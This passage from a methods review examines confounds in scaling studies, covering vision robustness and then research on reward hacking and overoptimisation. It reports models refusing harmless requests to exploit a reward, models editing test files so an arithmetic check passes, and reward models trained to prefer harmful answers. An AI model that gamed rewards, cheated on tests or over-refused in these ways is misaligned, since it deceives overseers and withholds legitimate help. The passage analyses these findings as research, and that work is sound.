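The two studies can both be right partly because they measure different things. Feuer and colleagues mainly report average accuracy on four sets of changed images, and a better network can raise that average without having any effective robustness. Their results also show a large effect of the data source across three models that use the same ResNet-50 and the same loss.

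| Training images | Accuracy on standard images | Accuracy on changed images |
|---|---|---|
| About 120,000 from ImageNet, 100 classes | 87.0% | 42.4% |
| About 1.2 million from ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 95.6% | 50.5% |
| About 1.2 million from JANuS, 100 classes | 90.8% | 65.5% |

The JANuS model is less accurate than the second model on standard images but 15 points more accurate on changed ones, though both were trained on about the same amount of data. The source of the training data is a likely reason, but the number of classes also differs.

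The JANuS tests of data scale have a similar problem. Accuracy on changed images rose from 42% to 70% as the training set grew twentyfold, but the larger sets also included images from OpenImages, LAION and YFCC. The rise is therefore consistent with Fang and colleagues' claim that dataset size has no effect on effective robustness when the data source stays the same.

Some disagreement about architecture remains. Among models trained only on ImageNet, VOLO, a recent transformer, scored 55% on sketches and the older VGG-16 scored 25%. Feuer and colleagues report that such gains are not proportional to standard accuracy and that some new networks depart from the earlier trend line. Averaged across tests, VOLO leads VGG-16 by 31 points, or by 25 without ImageNet-A, which was built from ResNet-50's mistakes and on which VGG-16 does especially badly.

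### Later tests of the loss

*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2025) varied the styles of the training images while keeping the amount of data similar. A CLIP model trained almost entirely on natural images scored 19.5% on sketches. Adding clip art, paintings and two other styles, but no set of sketches, raised this to 30.1%.

In a repeat of the experiment with ordinary supervised classifiers, more varied styles again improved robustness. This largely fills the gap in the earlier grid by showing that varied images help without a contrastive loss. But CLIP was consistently more robust than the classifiers, which suggests that its objective also contributes.

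The improvement does not seem to come only from training images that resemble the test images. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) cites evidence that CLIP remains robust after researchers remove such images. Kempf and colleagues describe a stronger test, in which removing all non-natural images lowered CLIP's generalisation to about the level of ImageNet models.

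*CNS-Bench* (2025) found a clearer effect of the objective. It compared supervised training with self-supervised pretraining, which uses no labels, followed by fine-tuning, on the same network and training data. Under gradual image changes, accuracy fell by an average of 7 points for a supervised model and 5 points for a model pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images. These figures are raw accuracy drops rather than effective robustness, and the models also differed in the number of training stages, but the results are still evidence against the view that only data matter.

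### Three rewards for the same model

For gaming, the most informative experiment changes the reward while keeping the algorithm fixed. Yao and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL models with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters to answer harmless requests about images and refuse risky ones. They used three rewards:

- The outcome-only reward gives 3 points for refusing a risky request and −3 for answering it. For a harmless request, it gives 1.5 points for answering and −1.5 for refusing.
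- The answer-aware reward uses smaller scores for refusing or answering and adds up to 3 points for words shared with a reference answer.
- The evidence-aware reward also gives credit for naming things visible in the image and subtracts points for words found in neither the reference answer nor a list of the image's contents.

A short calculation shows the loophole in the outcome-only reward. If a model assigns probability *p* to a request being risky, the expected advantage of refusing is

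6*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 9*p* − 3

Refusing therefore has the higher expected score whenever *p* is above one third. In the training set without ambiguous requests, 36% of requests were risky, so a model that couldn't tell risky requests from harmless ones would score highest by refusing everything. The penalty of 0.01 points per word increases the advantage of short refusals. If larger models recognise risky requests better, they gain less from refusing harmless ones, which is one way size could reduce gaming.

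These are the shares of answers that an AI judge labelled as gaming.

| Reward | Requests | 2 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | Clear | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Answer-aware | Clear | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Evidence-aware | Clear | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Answer-aware | Some ambiguous | 30.6% | 19.9% | 19.5% | 15.8% |

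Gaming fell as model size increased under every reward, and the answer-aware reward gave the lowest rate at every size. Under the outcome-only reward, even at 32 billion parameters, the judge still rated 55% of answers as worse than those the model had given before reinforcement learning. With the answer-aware reward, the average rating improved at all four sizes.

The judge comes from the same Qwen3-VL family as the trained models and also reads the reference answer, which another Qwen model wrote. The answer-aware reward encourages the trained model to use the reference answer's words, so part of that reward's advantage could come from answers that look more like the reference. The size comparison has a smaller flaw, which is that only the smallest model used compressed 4-bit weights in the supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

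Adding ambiguous requests also raised gaming under the outcome-only reward, from 42.6% to 48.1% at 2 billion parameters and from 33.2% to 39.3% at 4 billion. Yao and colleagues attribute the increase to the reward, which favours refusing ambiguous requests. But their ambiguous setting changes both the training and test data. The training set grows from 649 examples to 906, and 36% of the test questions are ambiguous. If the 2-billion-parameter model still gamed 42.6% of the clear questions, a rate of 58% on the ambiguous ones would explain its whole increase. Testing each trained model on both sets of questions would separate the effect of the training data from that of the test questions.

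The evidence-aware reward produced 2 to 3 percentage points more gaming than the answer-aware one at every model size. With 320 test questions, each rate has a sampling error of about 2 points, so the main support for a real difference is that it has the same direction at every size. Yao and colleagues attribute the increase to the keyword check, which a model can satisfy by listing objects. In a chart task where an AI model checked the evidence, adding evidence to the reward lowered gaming from 10.0% to 8.5%.

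The experiment changed the task as well as the checker, although the paper describes only the checker as changing. The same model was both the AI checker and the judge, so the reward also became more similar to the outcome measure. Isolating the checker's effect would require using both kinds of check on the same task and measuring gaming with a different judge.

### An interaction that depends on the scale

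Whether size and reward interact in these results depends on how we measure the change from 2 billion to 32 billion parameters.

| Measure | Outcome-only | Answer-aware |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming rate, smallest to largest model | 42.6% to 18.3% | 25.5% to 11.9% |
| Fall in percentage points | 24.3 | 13.6 |
| Largest model's rate ÷ smallest model's rate | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Largest model's odds ÷ smallest model's odds | 0.30 | 0.39 |

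Increasing model size reduces gaming by almost twice as many percentage points under the outcome-only reward as under the other reward, which looks like a substantial interaction between size and reward. The interaction nearly disappears when the reduction is measured as a ratio, because the largest model games a little less than half as often as the smallest under either reward. Measured in odds, the interaction falls between these two results.

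Each of these measures is valid. Someone deciding whether to pay for a larger model needs the difference in percentage points, which shows that the larger model would avoid about 243 gamed answers per 1,000 under one reward and 136 under the other. A researcher asking whether size and reward act independently might prefer the ratio, because the effects of two safeguards that each remove a fixed share of gaming would multiply. Researchers should choose the measure before the analysis, because otherwise they could report whichever one gives the more interesting result.

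Comparing only the smallest and largest models also makes the pattern look more regular than it is. The answer-aware rate is 0.60 times the outcome-only rate at 2 billion parameters, 0.50 at 4 billion, 0.76 at 8 billion and 0.65 at 32 billion. The test set is too small to show whether these ratios really differ.

Some interactions are present whichever scale is used to measure the outcome. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, for example, larger models achieved higher true reward with some proxies and lower true reward with others.

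### Changing only the algorithm

Yao and colleagues also compared three reinforcement-learning algorithms using a deliberately bad reward. The reward gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence, 1 point for similar refusals and −1 for anything else, with deductions for long answers. They ran this test only on models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and with different training data from the reward experiment, so the two experiments' rates are not comparable.

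The algorithms GRPO, RLOO and DAPO all score several answers to the same question and make the better ones more likely. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the difference by the spread of scores. RLOO compares each score with the average score of the other answers. DAPO modifies GRPO in several ways, such as using different limits on how far one update can change the model.

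Suppose one of eight answers uses the exact refusal sentence and scores 5, while the others score −1. In the standard form of RLOO, the successful answer gets a training signal of 5 − (−1) = 6. If, for another question, one answer scores −1 and the others score −1.5 because they are slightly too long, the best answer gets a signal of 0.5. Under GRPO, the best answer gets about 2.6 in both cases, because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards. RLOO therefore puts much more weight on the extreme reward than GRPO does, even though the reward function is the same.

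RLOO produced gaming in 67% to 68% of answers and GRPO in 48% to 53%, with little difference between model sizes. Size made a large difference under DAPO, where the rate fell from 67.2% with the smallest model to 48.5% and then 45.5% with the larger ones.

At 8 billion parameters, DAPO had a lower rate than GRPO, but the gap could be as small as 2.5 points. With 500 test questions, the sampling error of such a gap is about 3 points, so the change in ranking is uncertain. The smaller gap between DAPO and GRPO at larger sizes is better supported.

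The comparison also changed more than the algorithm's main formula. In the RLOO runs, the reward included the penalty for moving away from the original model. Yao and colleagues attribute DAPO's improvement to separate upper and lower limits on updates, but they report only a single value of 0.2. Testing that explanation would require a run in which only the limits changed.

### Different demonstrations before the same reward

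Changing the examples a model imitates before reinforcement learning can look like changing the objective, even if the reward and algorithm stay the same. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and its test in another. A model could solve the puzzle or edit the files to make the test pass. The proxy reward depended on whether the test passed, and the gold reward depended on whether the arithmetic was correct.

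When eight models went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. The researchers then trained the other six on 15,599 demonstrations, 1.2% of which involved cheating, before the same kind of reinforcement learning. Two of the six reached cheating rates of 80% to 90%. Because earlier training can affect the result, a study that compares rewards should start every run from the same checkpoint.

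In another experiment, Khalifa and colleagues fixed the number of demonstrations at 2,000 and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them examples of cheating. The cheating rate of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model levelled off at about 19% when 5% of the demonstrations showed cheating, and at about 45% to 52% when 10% or 20% did.

They attribute this to the share of cheating examples, in contrast to Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned documents matters most. But every set has 2,000 demonstrations, so the three shares correspond to 100, 200 and 400 examples, and share and number always change together. Comparing results across their experiments gives better evidence that the share matters. Llama-3.2-3B eventually cheated about 80% of the time after training on as few as 100 cheating examples among 2,000, but less than 20% of the time after about 187 among 15,599.

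### The same 1,000 pairs under three losses

Training on identical examples is a stricter way to compare objectives. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, took 1,000 questions from a single field, either medicine or finance. Each question had a sound answer and a harmful one, and they labelled the harmful one as preferred. They used these pairs to train both reward models, which score answers for use in training other models, and the language models those reward models were built from.

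The language models learned in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) taught them to reproduce the harmful answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) taught them from the full pairs. DPO and the reward models use a loss of the same form:

loss = −log σ(*s*(preferred) − *s*(rejected))

Here σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. In a reward model, *s* is the score the model gives the answer. In DPO, *s* is a constant times the log of the factor by which the answer's probability has changed since training began.

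The researchers then tested all the models on 799 new pairs from eight fields. The table shows how often each model preferred the harmful answer.

| Model family and training field | Language model before training | SFT | DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, finance | 24.8% | 56.1% | 71.2% | 97.6% |
| Llama, medicine | 24.8% | 54.2% | 66.8% | 87.6% |
| Qwen, finance | 22.5% | 47.4% | 30.9% | 95.7% |
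| Qwen, medicine | 22.5% | 46.3% | 30.0% | 91.5% |

Puri and Prakash conclude that reward models are more vulnerable to this kind of reversal. The training pairs were the same, but several things besides the loss differed. The reward models had already been trained on 26 million preference pairs. Before the new training, they preferred the harmful answer in none of the test pairs, while the language models preferred it in almost a quarter. SFT also left out the sound answers, so it used only half the text.

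The outcome measures differed too. For reward models, the researchers compared the scores the model was trained to give the two answers. For language models, they compared the answers' average log-probability per token, whereas DPO optimises how each answer's total log-probability changes from its starting value. A language model could therefore make the harmful answer much more likely than before and still rank it below the sound one. Measuring the DPO models by their training score as well would show how much of the gap comes from this difference.

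A control run gives a clue about the role of the reward model's earlier training. When Puri and Prakash trained the Llama reward model to prefer the politer of two sound answers, the average gap between its scores for sound and harmful answers shrank from 37 points to 3, though it still preferred the sound answer in 90.5% of pairs. Fine-tuning therefore greatly reduced the gap even without harmful labels, and the harmful labels reversed the preference. The politer answers were also longer and less specific, so the control did not fully isolate politeness.

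The ranking of the language-model objectives depends on the model and the outcome measured. DPO produced more harmful preferences than SFT in Llama, but fewer in Qwen. On open-ended questions, another AI judged between 1.2% and 8% of the answers after SFT to be misaligned, but none of the 800 after DPO. Most settings had only one run, so another seed might change the smaller differences. Researchers could test the effect of a reward model's objective more directly by building the reward model from the same starting weights as the DPO model, giving both the same initial preference training, and then training both on the harmful pairs.

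## Separating policy size, reward-model size and preference data in reward-hacking studies

Developers who train a chatbot on human preferences usually train two models. People first compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The developers then train the chatbot itself, called the policy, to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A claim that "scale makes reward hacking worse" could therefore refer to at least four factors:

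- policy size
- reward-model size
- preference data, meaning the number of compared pairs the reward model learns from
- the amount of optimisation, meaning how far training or selection pushes the policy's answers towards high scores

A larger reward model trained on more preference data should make fewer errors for a policy to exploit, but a larger policy or longer optimisation may find more of the errors that remain. A developer who scales all of these together sees only the net effect on reward hacking.

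### A large reward model in place of human judges

To study these factors, researchers need a gold reward at many points in many training runs, and asking people to rate that many answers would cost too much. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They treated its scores as the truth and proceeded as follows:

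1. A policy wrote pairs of answers to the same instruction, and the gold model marked the answer it scored higher as the preferred one.
2. The researchers collected 100,000 such comparisons and set aside 10,000 for validation.
3. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on the other 90,000. The proxies had 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimised policies with 1.2 billion or 6 billion parameters against a proxy, and scored the resulting answers with both the proxy and the gold model.

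They optimised either with reinforcement learning, which changes the policy's weights, or with best-of-*n* sampling, which leaves the weights unchanged, draws *n* answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

### The best-of-*n* law

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the new policy's answers with the original policy's:

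KL = average of ln(new probability ÷ original probability), over answers from the new policy

Suppose the original policy gives each of two answers half the time, and the new one gives the first answer 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.37. It would be zero if nothing had changed. For best-of-*n*, it depends only on *n*:

KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1) / *n*

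KL behaves like a squared distance, so the researchers took its square root, *d* = √KL. They found that the gold reward under best-of-*n* closely follows

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

where α is the initial gain per unit of distance, and β measures how quickly the proxy's errors erode it. Multiplying out gives α*d* − β*d*², whose slope is α − 2β*d*. The slope reaches zero at

*d* = α / 2β

and the gold reward there is α² / 4β. (A caption in the paper calls α / 2β the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) Beyond this point, the policy is over-optimised, and more selection lowers the gold reward. The table shows an invented case with α = 1 and β = 0.25.

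| Answers drawn per question | KL | *d* | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.66 |

If a better reward model halved β, the peak would be twice as high and twice as far away, at a KL of 16. Reaching it would take about 24 million answers per question, so a developer using best-of-*n* would never see the decline.

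Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results up to *n* = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to *n* = 60,000 and found that the formula still predicted the gold reward well. For reinforcement learning, they found a slightly different curve, *R* = *d*(α − β ln *d*), which peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1).

Random error in the proxy cannot explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus unrelated noise, and both follow a normal distribution. When selection raises the proxy score by one point, the expected gold score rises by

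variance of gold / (variance of gold + variance of noise)

With equal variances, the gold score would rise by half a point. This fraction is never negative, so this kind of noise makes the gold score's gains smaller than the proxy's but never turns them into losses. Gao and colleagues think the losses arise mainly because optimisation produces answers unlike any in the proxy's training data.

### Which sweep held what fixed

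Each experiment changed one of the other factors and followed the gold reward as KL increased.

| Factor changed | Levels | Held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-model size | 3 million to 3 billion | 1.2-billion-parameter policy, 90,000 comparisons |
| Preference data | Many amounts | 12-million-parameter reward model |
| Policy size | 1.2 and 6 billion | 12-million-parameter reward model, then one with 3 billion |
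| Penalty on KL | Several strengths | Policy and reward model, both with 1.2 billion |

Increasing reward-model size lowered β smoothly, so the gold reward peaked higher and at a larger KL. Under reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with reward-model size, so the effect of β can be calculated with α held fixed. With α = 1, for example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL of about 7 to about 20. The trend applies only to reward models with at least 3 million parameters, because it leaves out two smaller ones that had learned almost nothing from the comparisons.

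Adding a KL penalty to the reward made training settle at a lower KL but did not improve the gold reward at any given KL, so the penalty worked much like stopping training early. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing how much different methods optimise a policy. Reinforcement learning reached a much higher KL than best-of-*n* for the same improvement, partly because a policy can change in ways that raise KL without affecting either the proxy reward or the true reward. A study that compares two methods at equal KL may therefore compare a heavily optimised policy with a lightly optimised one.

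### New comparisons or more passes

For their best-of-*n* experiments, Gao and colleagues trained reward models at every combination of model size and amount of preference data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, they all improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. The effect of reward-model size therefore depends on the amount of preference data, and a study with only 1,000 comparisons would have shown almost no effect of size.

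The threshold might have been caused by too few training steps rather than too few comparisons. To check, the researchers trained some reward models for four passes over 2,000 comparisons and others for one pass over 8,000, which takes the same number of steps. The average validation losses are below; random guessing gives 0.693.

| Distinct comparisons | Passes | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.686 |
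| 2,000 | 4 | 0.684 |
| 8,000 | 1 | 0.655 |

The extra comparisons substantially raised the gold reward after optimisation, but the extra passes did not. In language-model pretraining, however, four passes over the same text were almost as good as new text. The researchers deliberately chose amounts on either side of the threshold, so the control does not show that repetition is equally useless for someone who already has 90,000 comparisons.

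The timing of the comparisons can matter too. Developers often collect new ones from the improved policy and retrain the reward model. If α and β stay the same and each of *k* rounds covers a distance of *d*/*k*, the reinforcement-learning formula gives a total of

*R* = *d*(α − β ln *d* + β ln *k*)

Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes later experiments in which repeated retraining slowed over-optimisation with diminishing returns, as the logarithm would suggest. Extra rounds usually bring extra data, so a study would have to keep the total number of comparisons equal to isolate the effect of timing.

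### A law for data and optimisation together

Gao and colleagues found that α and β changed less regularly with preference data than with reward-model size, and they gave no formula for the effect of data. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed that the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(ln *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the limit on KL.

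The formula comes from a selection problem in which each possible answer has a gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of *m* random draws is about σ√(2 ln *m*) above the average when *m* is large. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers and provide no information about any others, so the gain cannot grow faster than the square root of ln *M*. A policy within KL distance *K* of the original can also gain at most σ√(2*K*), and the smaller of the two limits applies.

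Taking the minimum makes data and optimisation interact, as these values of the formula show. The units are arbitrary because the law gives only the rate of growth.

| KL limit | 1,000 comparisons | 1,000,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 2.6 | 3.7 |

Researchers who capped KL at 4 would conclude that preference data has no effect, while those who capped it at 16 would find a large effect. The law implies that developers should raise the KL limit with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

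Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They increased *M* from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-*n* reached with up to 8,192 answers. The square root of ln *M* explained 95% to 99% of the variation in this peak across settings, a far better fit than *M* or √*M*.

The evidence for the square root itself is weaker. For the smallest proxy, plain ln *M* fitted about equally well, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. This is unsurprising because each fit had a free intercept and slope, and over this range of *M* a straight line in ln *M* can match the square-root curve to within about 4% of the curve's total rise. The square root fitted the larger proxies better, but only slightly.

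The numbers of prompts and weight updates also changed with the number of comparisons. Each prompt supplied 300 comparisons and each update used 600, so the smallest run had two prompts and one update, while the largest had 1,000 prompts and 500 updates. Gao and colleagues' control suggests that extra updates alone would do little, but it does not rule out an effect of prompt variety. Keeping all 1,000 prompts and varying the comparisons per prompt would separate the effect of prompt variety from that of the number of comparisons.

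The experiment does not vary policy size. Aouad and colleagues trained no policies and drew every answer from one fixed 4-billion-parameter model. They obtained similar results when they reweighted the model's answers to imitate an ideal form of reinforcement learning, but a policy that is actually trained may behave differently. The law also concerns the height of the peak, so it does not predict how quickly quality falls beyond it.

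### Four kinds of capability against one fixed proxy

Pan and colleagues' simulations isolate the policy's role in reward hacking, because their proxy rewards are fixed formulas, with no reward model or preference data to vary. Besides model size, they changed three other things that they expected to increase an agent's "optimization power", meaning the range of behaviour it can effectively search.

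| What increased | Setting | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | All nine proxies | Generally rose | Fell for five |
| Training steps | Atari game | Rose | Rose, then fell |
| Precision of the cars' acceleration | Traffic | Roughly constant | Fell |
| Share of people tested for infection | Epidemic response | No clear trend | Fell slightly |

These changes probably do not all measure the same thing. An agent with more power to optimise a proxy should achieve a higher proxy reward, but with greater precision and more testing, the true reward fell and the proxy reward did not rise. This differs from over-optimisation in Gao and colleagues' sense, where the proxy reward keeps rising.

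The Atari game provides a more direct comparison. One of its proxies gave too little weight to flying smoothly. Under this proxy, the true reward did not fall as models got larger, but it eventually fell with longer training, so a researcher who varied only model size would have concluded that the proxy was safe.

Pan and colleagues tested each of the three additional changes in only one setting, so an apparent difference between the effects of training steps and precision could equally come from the difference between an Atari game and a traffic simulation. The size comparison also varies two networks at once, because the algorithms train a critic, which estimates future reward, and the researchers always made it the same size as the policy network. A larger policy might therefore game a proxy partly because its critic gives better guidance. Testing a small grid of policy sizes, critic sizes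 and training lengths on one proxy would show which of them matters.

### Does a larger policy over-optimise sooner?

Gao and colleagues found little difference in over-optimisation between policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, contrary to their expectation. Against the same 12-million-parameter reward model, the two policies' gold rewards peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold rewards was nearly the same. The larger policy gained less from optimisation, but it had started from a higher gold reward. These results suggest a weak effect of policy size, but they cover only two sizes, and a trend could still appear beyond this fivefold range.

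*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) seems to disagree. The study used language models as judges, which gave their verdicts as text. Each policy wrote pairs of short stories, a judge chose the better story in each pair, and the policy learned from these choices through online DPO, which applies the DPO loss to new pairs throughout training. The gold model was a 32-billion-parameter judge.

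The researchers compared "Thinking" judges, which write out their reasoning before the verdict, with "Answer-Only" judges, which give the verdict immediately. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policies' gold ratings peaked during training. The main records end at about step 460.

| Policy size | Thinking judge | Answer-Only judge |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | About 320 | 420 |
| 8 billion | About 130 | 450 |

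Under Thinking judges, the policies with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters peaked near the end of the record, so larger policies declined earlier. This pattern did not appear under Answer-Only judges, so any effect of policy size here depends on the judge. The 8-billion policy reached the highest peak under the Thinking judge, so a developer who stopped training at the peak would still prefer it.

The disagreement may arise partly because Gao and colleagues located the peak by KL and Raychev and colleagues located it by training steps. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. If the same were true in Raychev and colleagues' study, both of their policies could have peaked at the same KL, provided that the larger one's KL at any given step was about six times the smaller one's, or (320 ÷ 130)². But in Gao and colleagues' study, KL grew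 more slowly for the larger policy than for the smaller one. Raychev and colleagues' surviving KL records cannot be used to check this explanation, because earlier processing altered some of them in ways the researchers could not fully reconstruct.

Another possible explanation is that the 8-billion-parameter policy was too large for its 4-billion-parameter judge. Gao and colleagues' results count against this as a general rule. Their 3-billion-parameter reward model was larger than one of their policies and half the size of the other, and the results resembled those with the tiny reward model.

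Chance is also a serious possibility, since Raychev and colleagues ran each combination once. Their ratings use the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a direct comparison. In one run, the gold rating rose from 414 to 542 in ten steps, so a second seed might move a peak considerably. The long declines are more convincing than the exact peaks. Under one Thinking judge, a 4-billion-parameter policy's gold rating fell from 803 at step 320 to 502 at step 460, while the judge's own rating of it rose from 1,808 to 1,971. At present, Gao and colleagues' finding of a weak effect is better supported when the peak is measured by KL. The early peak of the 8-billion-parameter policy is a good reason to test more policy sizes with several seeds.

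### Judge size and judge accuracy

Raychev and colleagues also varied judge size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters with a 4-billion-parameter policy. Larger Answer-Only judges produced better policies across this range, but the 8-billion Thinking judge did slightly better than the 14-billion one. These results broadly agree with Gao and colleagues that a larger reward model helps.

The researchers varied policy size with the judge fixed at 4 billion parameters, and judge size with the policy fixed at 4 billion. This cross-shaped design covers eight of the twenty possible combinations for each kind of judge. It cannot show whether a larger policy needs a larger judge, because no run changes both sizes from 4 billion, but it can compare adding parameters to the policy with adding them to the judge. Each rating below is the average of a run's five best snapshots.

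| Sizes | Answer-Only judge | Thinking judge |
|---|---|---|
| 8-billion policy, 4-billion judge | 1,645 | 1,402 |
| 4-billion policy, 8-billion judge | 1,513 | 1,488 |

The better allocation depends on the kind of judge. But the Thinking judges learned by reinforcement learning and the Answer-Only judges by imitating labels, so the comparison cannot show that writing out the reasoning caused the difference.

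Raychev and colleagues' results suggest that it is risky to replace reward-model size and preference data with a single measure of the reward model's quality. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust to optimisation, and found weak evidence for this. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, Thinking judges agreed with the gold model more often on fixed pairs of stories, but Answer-Only judges trained policies with higher peaks in seven of eight matched settings. An earlier version of one Thinking judge, with 79.2% agreement, also trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. Agreement on a fixed set of stories does not show which errors a policy will exploit once its own stories change.

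### When the policy is its own reward model

Researchers cannot vary policy size and reward-model size separately with direct alignment algorithms such as DPO. These methods derive the reward from the policy's own probabilities, so the policy and the implied reward model share the same parameters.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They combined each size with three losses and seven strengths of KL constraint. Their gold measure was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

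Over-optimisation appeared with all three losses. When the KL constraint was weak, models often performed best after training on only a quarter of the preference data, then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest in KL and started to decline almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to decline.

The larger Pythia model is both a larger policy and a larger implied reward model, and Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models delay over-optimisation. The benefit may come entirely from the larger reward model, or from both. This result therefore does not necessarily contradict the weak effect of policy size in Gao and colleagues' study or the early decline of the large policy in Raychev and colleagues'. To separate the two effects, researchers could train separate reward models from the same Pythia checkpoints and combine every reward-model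 size with every policy size.

The loss mattered as well. Let *x* be the scaled gap between the implied rewards of the preferred and rejected answers. The three losses are

DPO: −ln σ(*x*)

SLiC: max(0, 1 − *x*)

IPO: (*x* − 1)²

DPO always favours a larger gap, SLiC stops favouring one once the gap reaches 1, and IPO penalises gaps above 1. IPO generally kept KL lower and led to less over-optimisation, with little or none in the largest model. SLiC behaved much like DPO, so merely removing the incentive for a larger gap does not seem to have been enough to reduce over-optimisation.

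The same study shows how pooling model sizes can mislead. Among IPO models of one size, how accurately a model's implied rewards classified preferences had no discernible relation to the quality of its summaries. When sizes were pooled, more accurate models seemed to write somewhat better summaries, but Rafailov and colleagues found that this relation came entirely from size, because larger models were better at both.

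### What a synthetic gold model leaves untested

A gold model is itself a reward model and can be wrong. Gao and colleagues give the example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", for which the gold model scored the answer "A sponge" at 0.48. The answer that a proxy ranked highest out of 30,000 was a remark about potholes damaging vehicles, and the gold model scored it at 0.55. A person would probably call this a failure of optimisation, but it counts as an improvement by the study's measure.

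Raychev and colleagues' gold model learned from Reddit votes on stories written by people, and it matched 79% of the votes on stories it had not seen. This does not show that it can judge stories from a heavily optimised policy. In one combination with an Answer-Only judge, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated snapshot had the same opening line. A different AI judge compared stories from policies trained with the two kinds of judge and chose the Answer-Only policy's story in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to confirm the gold model's ranking.

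Errors that the proxy and gold models share are especially hard to detect. If both overrate long answers, a policy that pads its answers will raise both scores, and the study will miss the reward hacking. All the judges in Raychev and colleagues' main experiment came from the Qwen3 family, and all of Gao and colleagues' reward models used the GPT-3 design. Aouad and colleagues reduced the risk of shared errors by pairing a Llama-based gold model with Qwen3 proxies.

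Human preference labels are also noisier than those in Gao and colleagues' study, where the labels always favoured the answer that the gold model scored higher, because people disagree with one another and make mistakes. Aouad and colleagues added random errors that reversed about a third of the labels, and the peak still grew in much the same way. That test doesn't cover consistent human biases, such as trusting a confident tone, which don't average out as comparisons accumulate the way random errors do.

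The sweeps of reward-model size and preference data therefore measure only how quickly a proxy comes to agree with whatever labelled its data. With human labels, a larger proxy would also learn the labellers' mistakes more accurately, and a policy could keep exploiting them however large the proxy became. Gao and colleagues regard the absence of this source of over-optimisation as their main limitation.

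Rafailov and colleagues avoided part of the problem by using preference labels from people and GPT-4 to judge the outputs. However, a model that increasingly satisfies the human labellers may look over-optimised merely because GPT-4's judgements differ from theirs.

A small human study could test the gold model by having people rate answers from before, at and after the peak in gold reward, for the smallest and largest proxies. If their ratings started to fall before the gold reward did, the synthetic experiment would have overestimated how much optimisation is safe. If this happened only with the largest proxy, the experiment would also have overestimated the benefit of reward-model size.

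## What stays confounded in practice

A researcher who changes only model size can still compare a well-trained model with a badly trained one, because the best learning rate usually depends on size. Giving models the same settings and tuning them equally well are different controls, and they can lead to different results. Suppose a researcher trains two models at two learning rates, and each rate gives a different model its lowest loss. Comparing the models at either rate would put one of them at a disadvantage.

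| Attack success rate | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate best for the small model | 40% | 44% |
| Learning rate best for the large model | 52% | 35% |

Extra size seems to cut the success rate by 17 points at the learning rate that suits the large model, but to raise it by 4 points at the one that suits the small model. When each model is trained at its own best learning rate, the success rate falls by 5 points with size, from 40% to 35%. This comparison is usually the most useful, because it shows what a competent developer would get at each size. But "best" means lowest loss, and the learning rate with the lowest loss may not produce the most robust model. Tuning each model this way therefore doesn't remove the learning rate's own effect on robustness.

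### The Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling laws

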